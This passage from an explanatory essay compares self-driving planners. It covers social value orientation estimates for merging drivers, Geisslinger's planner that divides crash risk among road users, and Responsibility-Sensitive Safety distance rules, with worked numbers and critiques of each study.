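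To find out which B it is dealing with, A signals and drifts towards the line. After one second, a cooperative B should be 0.5 metres behind where he would have been at constant speed, and a selfish B should be 1 metre ahead of it. Suppose A's sensors put him 0.3 metres behind. The planner scores each candidate angle by how close its prediction came:

score = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the predicted and the measured position, and σ sets how much error the planner tolerates. With σ = 0.5 metres, the scores are 0.92 for the cooperative B and 0.03 for the selfish one. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, B is now cooperative with about 96% probability.

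Half a second later the two predictions are 3.4 metres apart, so the remaining doubt should quickly shrink. If B accelerates instead, the estimated angle falls and A stays in its lane. Schwarting and colleagues consider a range of angles and plan with the most likely one. In this example, that would mean ignoring the 4% chance that B is selfish. Waiting the extra half second would be wiser.

A would learn very little about the other driver by waiting, so it has to start interacting with him before it can judge him. In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the other driver's true angle was 80°. The planner's estimate was poor and uncertain while the cars were too far apart to affect each other, became accurate as they negotiated the merge, and drifted from the true value afterwards.

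### How much the predictions improved

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM, a public dataset of human driving on US Highway 101. Their baseline planned each driver's path separately and treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table gives the average squared error in position relative to that baseline.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
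|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The last row shows the 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in metres shrinks by only about 13%. The game between selfish drivers improves on the baseline by 5%, so most of the gain comes from the angles. The drivers' rewards came from the same dataset, so the advantage could be smaller on other roads.

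In one recorded merge, the planner first estimates that the driver with the right of way is selfish, and he leaves too little room for the other car. Three seconds later he drops back and his estimated angle rises. After the other car has merged, he closes the gap and the angle falls again. A person's character doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to describe what a driver is doing at the moment more than what he is like. That may be enough to plan the next few seconds, but it is a weak basis for predicting how he will treat the next car. Similarly, Schwarting and colleagues found merging drivers more competitive than the other drivers, which may reflect their situation more than their personality.

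### Better predictions and fewer crashes

A smaller average error may not mean fewer crashes. If the method predicts 91 harmless merges slightly better and still mistakes one selfish driver for a cooperative one, its average error falls but the crash still happens. A planner could also use better predictions to enter tighter gaps, which would save time without reducing the risk. The test couldn't measure crashes because the recorded drivers could not react to a self-driving car. In a simulated left turn, the car let two selfish drivers pass and turned in front of an altruistic one, but the simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumes.

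In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to change lanes using an estimate of how likely the driver behind it in the next lane was to yield. The car collided in 7.5% of 5,000 test runs, compared with 16.7% for a car trained by the same learning method without the estimate. That is a large reduction, but the collision rate is still far too high for the car to be usable.

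SVO may have contributed little to it. The estimate also used the distance between the cars and their relative speed and acceleration, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it without SVO. Their version of the angle is

φ = arctan(distance the car has moved ÷ distance the other driver has moved),

measured over the same short interval. Two vehicles at equal speeds therefore score 45°, even if neither driver has noticed the other. In one of their examples, a driver approaches at 42 metres per second while the car does 30, which gives 36°, and he yields. In another, the driver approaches at 40, which gives 37°, and he passes. At the start, the driver who won't yield has the slightly more cooperative score. The angle separates them only once one has begun to slow down, which the planner could also have seen from his speed. Wang and colleagues also used SVO scores to help label the 36 recorded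 encounters on which they trained the estimate, so some of the link between the score and yielding is built in.

### An ambulance among partly cooperative drivers

Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles*, used social value orientation (SVO) to plan the path of a simulated self-driving ambulance through highway traffic. The ambulance was selfish, and the human drivers were selfish towards one another but had a separate SVO towards the ambulance, because people may make way for an ambulance when they wouldn't for an ordinary car.

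Caring about the ambulance was not enough to make the drivers move. When a driver's planner treats the ambulance's path as fixed, it calculates that nothing he does can change how far the ambulance gets. His concern for the ambulance therefore doesn't affect his plan, and he stays in his lane. The ambulance then has no better plan than to stay behind him. Each is responding correctly to the other's plan, so even a fully altruistic driver can remain in the way. Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this is miscoordination if the driver and the ambulance share the single goal of getting the ambulance through.

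To fix this, each driver plans the first rounds of the calculation as if he also controlled up to two vehicles behind him, possibly including the ambulance. He can then find that the ambulance would get through if he moved over. After those rounds, he goes back to planning only his own path.

Buckman and colleagues ran the simulation with ten arrangements of dense traffic on a two-lane road and gave all the drivers the same angle each time.

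| Drivers' angle towards the ambulance | Mean distance in 38 seconds | Median distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 473 m | 467 m | 27 m |
| 30° | 501 m | 506 m | 13 m |
| 45° | 506 m | 506 m | 0.2 m |
| 90° (altruistic) | 505 m | 506 m | 4 m |

The reported 8% improvement matches the medians, while the means at 0° and 45° differ by 7%. Most of the benefit appears by 30°. Selfish drivers also made the ambulance's trip less predictable, because it sometimes got stuck behind a group of them. In light traffic, the drivers' angle made no difference.

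The experiment measures how much drivers' cooperation helps an ambulance that knows how cooperative they are. Buckman and colleagues assume that the ambulance has already learned every driver's rewards and angle. They warn that if an estimate is wrong, the vehicles may be playing different games and their plans may diverge. They also warn that the method can't guarantee safety without communication. Sirens and the legal duty to pull over would probably make real drivers easier to predict than drivers who decide by their angle alone.

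### What one angle leaves out

These planners can fail to distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SocialDriveGen* that a single scale of social preference confuses someone who cares a lot about his own safety and little about others' with someone who cares little about either. The angle sets only the ratio between the two concerns, not how strong either is. If a planner estimates 0° for both drivers and relies on them to brake hard when a collision is close, the selfish driver brakes to protect himself, but the reckless one may not.

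Tian and colleagues also argue that drivers can't see one another's goals. B may guess that A would dislike a crash or hard braking, but not that A is trying to reach the next exit. In their alternative, a driver's total reward is

λ × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × other's safety and comfort) + progress towards own goal.

A low λ describes a driver who wants to reach his destination and cares little about anyone's safety. When Tian and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.3 in simulated traffic at φ = 0°, the driver's score for completing his own task rose from 0.37 to 0.69. The two settings produce different behaviour, but the study's purpose was to generate varied traffic for testing self-driving cars. It didn't examine whether including λ improves predictions of real drivers or prevents crashes.

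Hidden goals also make the angle hard to estimate. In the merge above, B makes room if his own loss is less than w times A's gain. If the planner assumes that yielding delays B by 2 seconds and saves A 6, it infers from his yielding that w is above 1/3. But if B is about to leave the highway and loses only 0.2 seconds, his yielding shows only that w is above 1/30. He may be almost entirely selfish, and the planner would be wrong to predict that he will also yield when it delays him more. Updating the estimate during the encounter helps once B's behaviour changes, but it doesn't reveal why he slowed down.

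### Taking advantage of cooperative drivers

If the estimates are accurate, a selfish car can push in ahead of considerate drivers and yield to the others. This isn't always bad. If B gives up 2 seconds to save A 6, together they gain 4. But suppose A could merge behind B just as easily and lose only 1 second. B can't know this, so when he sees A in a lane that is about to end, he assumes A needs the gap and makes room. A gains 1 second and B loses 2.

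Only considerate drivers would have to make way for the car, and they would have to do so repeatedly. Some might learn to close the gap instead, as people in the repeated encounters learned to pass. Sagheb and colleagues similarly worry that people may drive more aggressively if cars repeatedly merge in front of them.

A can estimate B's angle and still use any angle of its own. With w = 1, A would merge behind B in this example, because its gain of 1 second is smaller than B's loss of 2. Schwarting and colleagues leave the choice of A's angle open, so a company could use their planner in a car that drives considerately or aggressively. They say that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car, but that the car could also take its angle from the user or become more competitive while merging.

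*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds the other driver's inconvenience to the car's objective. In its simulations, a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human driver brake. A moderately courteous car left a larger gap, and the most courteous one left enough room for the driver to maintain speed. When turning left, the selfish car cut across at once, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection for the driver to pass.

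## A planner that divides crash risk between passengers and others

A car can accept a few seconds of delay to let others go first and still put most of the risk of injury on someone else, for example by passing close to a cyclist to stay clear of a truck. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), presents a planner that estimates the risk to each road user and divides it according to explicit principles. The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in 2023.

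Geisslinger and colleagues worried that manufacturers would program cars selfishly, since buyers prefer cars that protect them. They also wanted to follow the advice of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group's report, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, makes twenty recommendations. (Bonnefon also led the surveys of car buyers.) As Geisslinger and colleagues summarise it, the group treats dilemmas about whom to sacrifice as an extreme case of managing risk, and recommends "shared ethical principles in risk management". It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users.

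### Estimating the risk to each road user

Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible trajectories, each of which specifies where the car will be at every moment of the next couple of seconds. For each trajectory and each road user, it calculates

risk = probability of a collision × harm from the collision.

A neural network predicts other road users' positions as bell-shaped probability distributions, much like those in the prediction system that Havlak and Campbell added to Skynet. The chance of hitting a road user at a given moment is roughly the share of that road user's distribution that lies within the area the car would occupy.

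Harm runs from 0, where nobody is hurt, to 1. To estimate it, Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to relate the details of a collision to the probability of a serious injury. The main input is how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. If B hits A,

change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × speed of B relative to A.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 8 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The planner then calculates

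harm = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c₂)),

where c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit and the crash records supply all three numbers. People without a vehicle around them have a separate curve, which gives more harm for the same change in speed.

The model ignores property damage and personal features such as age and sex. Geisslinger and colleagues also corrected a bias in the records, where a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Without the correction, the planner could have favored hitting the front passenger's side.

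### Five principles in one cost

The planner sorts the trajectories into four levels, from worst to best: those the car cannot physically drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It always chooses from the best level that contains a trajectory. Among valid trajectories, it picks the one with the best total score for risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, it considers only risk.

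The maximum acceptable risk is the first of the five principles. The other four determine the risk cost:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Smallest total | The average of all road users' risks |
| Equality | The average difference between the risks of each pair of road users |
| Worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
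| Responsibility | A discount on the risk of anyone who is responsible for the danger |

With k₁, k₂ and k₃ as weights, the formula is

risk cost = k₁ × average risk + k₂ × average difference + k₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − k₁ × discount.

The harm term leaves out the probability of a collision, which is usually tiny, so it would dwarf the other terms if the power γ didn't shrink it. For the discount, the planner multiplies each person's risk by r, a number from 0 to just below 1 that expresses how responsible that person is. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) then divides the sum by the number of road users, but the formula in the 2022 paper omits this division. With two road users, one of whom has r = 0.6, the 2022 formula would subtract more for that person's risk than the average had added, so the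 planner could gain by endangering that person.

### Three ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car with one passenger can pass a cyclist on any of three trajectories. The risks below are invented and far higher than in normal driving.

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.010** | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| B | 0.030 | **0.015** | **0.045** | 0.030 | 0.015 |
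| C | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.050 | **0.026** | **0.002** |

A planner that puts its passenger first picks A, and one that minimises total risk picks B. C has the most equal split and the lowest risk for whoever is worse off. A cap of 0.040 on anyone's risk rules out A, and even a passenger-first planner would then choose C.

Without a cap, a planner that minimises the passenger's risk plus w times the cyclist's never picks C, whatever the weight w. It picks A if w is below about 0.57 and B if w is above that. It can pick C only if it also accounts for how the risk is divided, as the equality term does. With only the average and equality terms, the planner prefers C to B when k₂ is more than about a fifth of k₁.

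The planner's worst-off term depends only on the size of a possible harm, not its probability, so it doesn't use the "higher of the two" column. Suppose the cyclist's risk in C is a 4% chance of a collision with harm 0.6, while no collision in B would cause harm above 0.3. The term then favours B, although C has the lower risk for the worse-off person. Geisslinger acknowledges the criticism that a planner following this principle can accept a much more likely harm to avoid a very unlikely disaster that is only slightly worse.

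### Results in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They gave the planner's principles equal weight and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

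Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the selfish and ethical planners exposed their own car to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower risks. The dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from a survey and tests three of the principles alone. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated accidents, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The figures for other vehicles are the totals for all other road users minus those for pedestrians and cyclists.

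| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (mixed principles) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Smallest total only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The selfish planner caused more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical one, but only 2% more harm in total, so in these scenes selfishness mostly changed who was hurt. Comparing these planners isolates the effect of selfishness better than comparing cars trained on different rewards, because the planners differ only in how they count risk and none had to learn to drive.

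Harm to the planner's own car was about 6% higher with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and harm to other vehicles was about a third higher. The average estimated risk to the planner's own car was about 50% higher, though still only 3.4 in 100,000.

Minimising total risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists nearly as well as the full mixture did, with slightly less harm overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from counting everyone's risk, and the fairness terms added little. Equalising risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best but caused 36% more overall harm than minimising total risk.

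The small differences are not reliable. The gap between the selfish and ethical totals is 0.33, less than one severe injury, so a single crash could reverse it. The scenes are also much harder than ordinary traffic, and the winning entries in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% to 50% of them. A slow vehicle could even hit a stationary car from behind, because it would not brake. The results all come from simulation, although TUM (2023) planned road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR.

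Setting a maximum acceptable risk changed total harm more than switching from selfish to ethical planning did. With a cap of 1 in 100,000, the ethical planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00, while each group's share stayed about the same. A stricter cap of 1 in a million gave a slightly higher total of 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that driving slowly or stopping can cause accidents when other road users don't react.

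The cap can also change which manoeuvre the planner chooses. In one scene, the car follows a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, the planner accepts more risk the further the car's speed falls below its target, and it chooses to overtake. With a cap of 1 in 10 million, it keeps the car behind the scooter without needing a rule that sets a safe distance. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. If it looks ahead 1 second instead of 2, it may not be able to assess the risk before the car starts to overtake.

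### Who should choose the weights

The 2022 paper doesn't recommend any weights. Geisslinger and colleagues say that road users should agree on them, and that countries, cultures and even individuals may want different ones. For his dissertation, Geisslinger surveyed people's preferences online, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness better when they don't know which position they will occupy.

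Each of the nine questions offered two ways to divide risk between two strangers. In the sample question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other no risk. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. Both options have a total risk of 0.48. The second divides it more equally, but the first avoids the worst harm. Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each participant's answers.

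After he removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to minimising total risk, 34.7% to protecting the worst-off and 11.7% to equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. But individual weights varied widely, and 80% of participants were men, most of them young and German, so the averages are a poor substitute for a public decision.

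The choice of weights can change the decision even in a simple case. If the planner in the cyclist example uses only the average weights for minimizing total risk and for equality, it ranks C slightly above B. A participant who gave equality no weight would have chosen B, which exposes the cyclist to less risk.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published criticism that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Geisslinger accepts that they conflict and gives this as a reason for combining them. For instance, a planner that followed only equality would choose certain, greatest possible harm to two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to only one of them. Combining principles avoids such extreme choices, but someone still has to decide how much weight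 to give each one.

Another planner, described in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), ranks road users and reduces the risk of the highest-ranked first, then the next, and so on. It would pick B if the cyclist came first and A if the passenger did. This removes the need for exact weights, but the order is just as contentious. In a recent book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom cars save, a message that Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls hard to accept.

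### Mistakes in the estimates

The planner can divide risk fairly only if it estimates the risk correctly. It allows for errors in predicting where others will go, but not for errors in detecting or locating them. If the software misses a cyclist, the planner counts no risk to her, so changing the weights cannot protect her.

The predicted probability distributions can also extend beyond the road into places a vehicle cannot reach. That leaves too little probability on the road, so the planner underestimates the chance of collision. Geisslinger suggests using distributions that stay within the drivable area.

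The harm model also doesn't account for the number of people in a vehicle. In the example, a second passenger with the same risk as the first would change the totals to 0.070 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.076 for C. A planner that counted every person would then switch from B to A, the worst trajectory for the cyclist, while one that assigned a single risk to the whole car would still choose B.

Geisslinger and colleagues reply that the model can't be arbitrarily accurate and that errors shouldn't stop engineers from including ethics in the software. This is a reasonable argument against waiting for a perfect model, since a planner that ignores risk still distributes it among people, and did much worse in the simulation. But the argument doesn't show that the estimates are good enough to justify moving risk from one person to another.

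### Careless pedestrians and responsibility

A car that takes on risk to protect pedestrians may encourage some of them to step out in front of it, as Millard-Ball predicts. The responsibility principle is meant to discourage this. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules. If a cyclist would have to leave her area to be in a collision, for example by running a red light, the planner can treat her as responsible and give less weight to her risk. It always gives slightly less weight to the risk to motor vehicles, because their mass and speed add more danger to traffic.

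If the cyclist in the example has r = 0.5, the discounted totals are 0.035 for A, 0.0375 for B and 0.038 for C. The planner now prefers A, which more than triples the cyclist's risk compared with B. A cap of 0.040 on her actual risk would still rule out A, so the cap limits how much someone can lose by breaking a rule.

Geisslinger acknowledges that people could see the discount as a punishment. A car also can't tell why someone broke a rule, and Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life. They leave the values of r to future research, and their simulation couldn't show whether the discount changes anyone's behaviour. The discount seems unlikely to deter many people, since a pedestrian can't see r and the car will usually still brake.

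### Other cars with other rules

Cyclists benefit from a planner like this even if only one company uses it, but that company's passengers take on extra risk for people outside while rival cars may not do the same. A common legal cap on risk would reduce this disadvantage, much as Gogoll and Müller argue a mandatory ethics setting would. Geisslinger's proposals for industry and policymakers include reporting and disclosure duties and a set of test scenarios. Tests would be especially useful because the selfish and ethical planners' trajectories look almost the same in any single scene, so other road users couldn't easily tell which planner a car was using.

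A shared rule would not prevent collisions between cars that each expect the other to wait. The simulation doesn't test such encounters, because it contains only one car that makes decisions.

Tolksdorf and colleagues address part of the problem by considering how predictable the car is to others. Suppose a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car's software has calculated that the manoeuvre will leave enough room, but the other driver doesn't know this, so the risk is higher from that driver's point of view. They argue that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues misses such differences because it estimates every risk from its own car's perspective. This criticism is fair for differences in uncertainty. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt, but its harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different values.

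The planner can minimise the risk to its own car (egoistic), the risk to other road users (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). In tests on 683 CommonRoad scenes of junctions, merges and highway driving, the collective setting reduced the estimated risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% compared with the egoistic setting, and increased the car's own by 7% to 9%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk, because it endangered the car without making others consistently much safer than the collective setting did.

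Considering others' views didn't always make the car more hesitant. In one merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't. At the T-junctions, the egoistic car tended to turn in front of approaching traffic while the collective car tended to wait, but the collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average.

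These results are estimates of risk, not counts of injuries, and the other vehicles again followed fixed paths. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. On a real road, the car would have to estimate whether a driver had seen it. If it wrongly concluded that the driver had, it would take the narrow gap when it should wait.

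## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: fixed rules for distance and right of way

If fixed rules keep a car far enough away from everyone, it has less need to estimate other drivers' motives or to divide risk among them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car may pursue any goals its designers choose, but it must keep certain distances and respond in a set way when a distance becomes too short. If every road user obeys the rules, there are no collisions. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which sells driving software and would benefit if the industry adopted its model.

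"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a mathematical proof of safety because test driving can't supply enough evidence. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours, and the paper assumes that the public would accept machines only at a thousandth of that rate. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The argument is right about deaths, but more common events can be measured with far fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used about 50 million miles to compare Waymo's overall crash rate with that of human drivers.

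### Five rules of common sense

RSS expresses in formulas what tort law, the law of compensation for harm, calls the duty of care. This is the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce it to five rules:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move into their path.
3. Treat right of way as "given, not taken".
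4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Avoid any crash you can, unless doing so would cause another.

For each pair of cars, the software calculates a safe distance along the road and another across it. The situation is dangerous only if the cars are closer than the safe distance in both directions. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close along the road, but they are safe as long as neither drifts towards the other. When a situation becomes dangerous, the cars must, after a short response time, either brake or reduce their sideways speed, depending on which gap became too short last.

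The rules limit what the car does without changing its objective, so they constrain a selfish planner as much as a considerate one. Outsiders can also measure a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, but they can't see how much weight its planner gives to other people.

But the rules only prevent collisions. A selfish car on a highway can obey all five and still not make room for a car merging from a ramp, which then has to stop.

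### Why right of way is "given, not taken"

In the two-car game, the cars crash when both go because each expects the other to yield. RSS first gives one route priority, for example with a stop sign or a traffic light. The car with priority may drive normally, but the other may approach only while it can still stop short of the priority route.

The third rule requires the car with priority to brake if another car has entered its path anyway and there is enough distance left to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green must stop for it.

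A crash at the junction therefore requires both that one car enters without priority and that the other is too close to stop or fails to brake. Neither planner may assume that the other driver will be courteous. When Google's test car pulled out in front of a bus in 2016, its software had predicted that the bus would let it in. Under RSS, the software would have had to check whether the bus had room to stop, whatever its driver intended.

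If neither route has priority, both cars must brake as soon as they might reach the same spot at the same time. With the numbers from the two-car game, each then loses 6 seconds instead of 298, but both still have to wait.

### The following distance

The first rule requires a gap long enough to prevent a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car keeps speeding up until it responds, then brakes until it stops.

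A car travelling at speed v that slows down at a steady rate b needs v / b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v / 2, so its braking distance is v² / 2b. The required gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

**gap = v_r × ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f**

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

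Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear speed × response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
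| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| **Required gap** | | **40.4 m** |

At this speed, 40.4 metres is almost exactly the two-second gap of the familiar rule of thumb.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one starts from the fact that a dangerous moment must come before any crash. At the first dangerous moment, the gap is only just too short, so the rear car can still stop in time by responding as the rule requires. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is too short. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

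A car with several neighbours works out its response to each separately and obeys the strictest limit. This is possible because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to make way for a fast car behind it, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule for following distance with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion, and confirmed that the rule prevents collisions in the model. This removes most of the doubt about the mathematics but doesn't show that a real car's brakes and sensors behave as the model assumes.

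### How self-interest returns through the numbers

The required gap depends heavily on what the company assumes about its own car and about others.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, instead of 8 | 32.0 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5 | 31.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 12.8 m |
| Front car could stop on the spot | 65.4 m |

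Two companies can both truthfully say that their software applies the formula, even if they assume different braking rates. A company that assumes its car will brake at 8 m/s² can follow 27.6 metres closer than one that assumes 4 m/s². Its passengers arrive slightly sooner, and fewer drivers cut in front of them. If the car does brake that hard whenever it has to, nobody is worse off. But if worn tyres or a wet road limit it to 4 m/s² and the car in front makes an emergency stop, it hits that car while travelling about 39 km/h faster than it.

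The people in the front car share the harm but had no say in the assumption. Suppose the shorter gap saves the passengers 10 seconds per trip, and a crash harms the people in each car as much as losing 1,000,000 seconds would. A company that counts only its own passengers (w = 0) accepts up to one extra crash in 100,000 trips, while one that counts both cars equally (w = 1) accepts up to one in 200,000. The weight a company gives to others can therefore still affect an RSS design through its assumptions.

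Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that choosing the numbers in these rules means trading safety against usefulness, and they want regulators to set them. This is a good answer to the problem of self-interest, because common numbers would stop companies from competing by assuming better brakes. But it requires a regulator willing to choose the numbers and test whether each car's brakes meet them.

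Assumptions about hidden road users matter in the same way. A car that had to consider every possible speed behind every obstacle could never pull out of a side street, so the fourth rule lets it ignore unreasonable speeds. For example, it may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly jump into the road. An assumption like this would have excused the approach speed of a Waymo that hit a girl who ran out from a queue of cars near a school. RSS allows different assumptions for different places, so a regulator could require cars to expect running children outside schools.

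### What the proof takes for granted

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) contains the best numerical examination of the formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast, but the results are not especially favorable to the formula.

They found that the formula can give too short a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. It compares only where the two cars stop, but the rear car may hit the front one before then. In the example, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, and the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still responding, and the rear car then needs another moment to slow to the front car's speed. The corrected formula gives a required gap of 1.9 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so it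 doesn't cover this case. The case could still arise if a company was optimistic about its own brakes and about other drivers.

Koopman and colleagues also calculated the gap at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) for a range of road conditions and brakes. They gave braking as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 m/s²).

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
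|---|---|---|
| Over 1 g | Under 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | Over 1 g | 727.2 m |

The last figure is the rear car's whole stopping distance, which is the gap needed if the front car stops instantly. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep too large a gap to be useful on a dry road, but one that always assumed a dry road could crash on ice. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry highway or a hill with ice, and proving a safe gap for each. The car then estimates which set it is in. This gives sensible gaps in good weather, but the safety guarantee depends on the estimate being right.

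**Sensing errors.** The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that its measurements of position and speed are correct. In the 2007 collision, Talos mistook the slowly moving Skynet for a fixed obstacle, and a car with the same sensors would probably have applied RSS to the wrong kind of object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object, so that both have to fail before the car misses something. If each system fails in one hour out of 31,600 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 affects both systems, for instance because of fog, they fail together about 30 times as often.

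Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees no collisions only if everyone follows its rules. A car boxed in on a highway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. The fifth rule requires a car to avoid a collision if it can, but the car plans its escape assuming the other car will keep moving as it is.

A rule-breaker can also cause a crash without being in it. For example, the car in front may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stopped vehicle. At 30 metres per second, even a following car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. RSS doesn't require the following car to leave that much room, because that car may assume that the one in front was keeping its own safe distance. If the following car hits the stopped vehicle, the rules may assign responsibility to neither of them.

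Mobileye's claims are therefore about responsibility. According to its *Implementing the RSS Model*, a car that follows RSS will never cause an accident, and the company believes such cars would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. The first claim follows from the definitions if the sensors work and the assumptions hold. The second is a hope that matches the target Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set at the start. People the car hits can be hurt just as badly in accidents for which it is not responsible.

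The third rule works well when both cars agree on who has priority, but two cars that reach a four-way stop together may not agree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one car is 20 metres from a crossing and the other is 20.1 metres away. They argue that such a small difference doesn't matter, because the order of the cars matters only when they are a safe distance apart, and then it is obvious. This argument addresses the danger of a crash but not who should move first afterwards.

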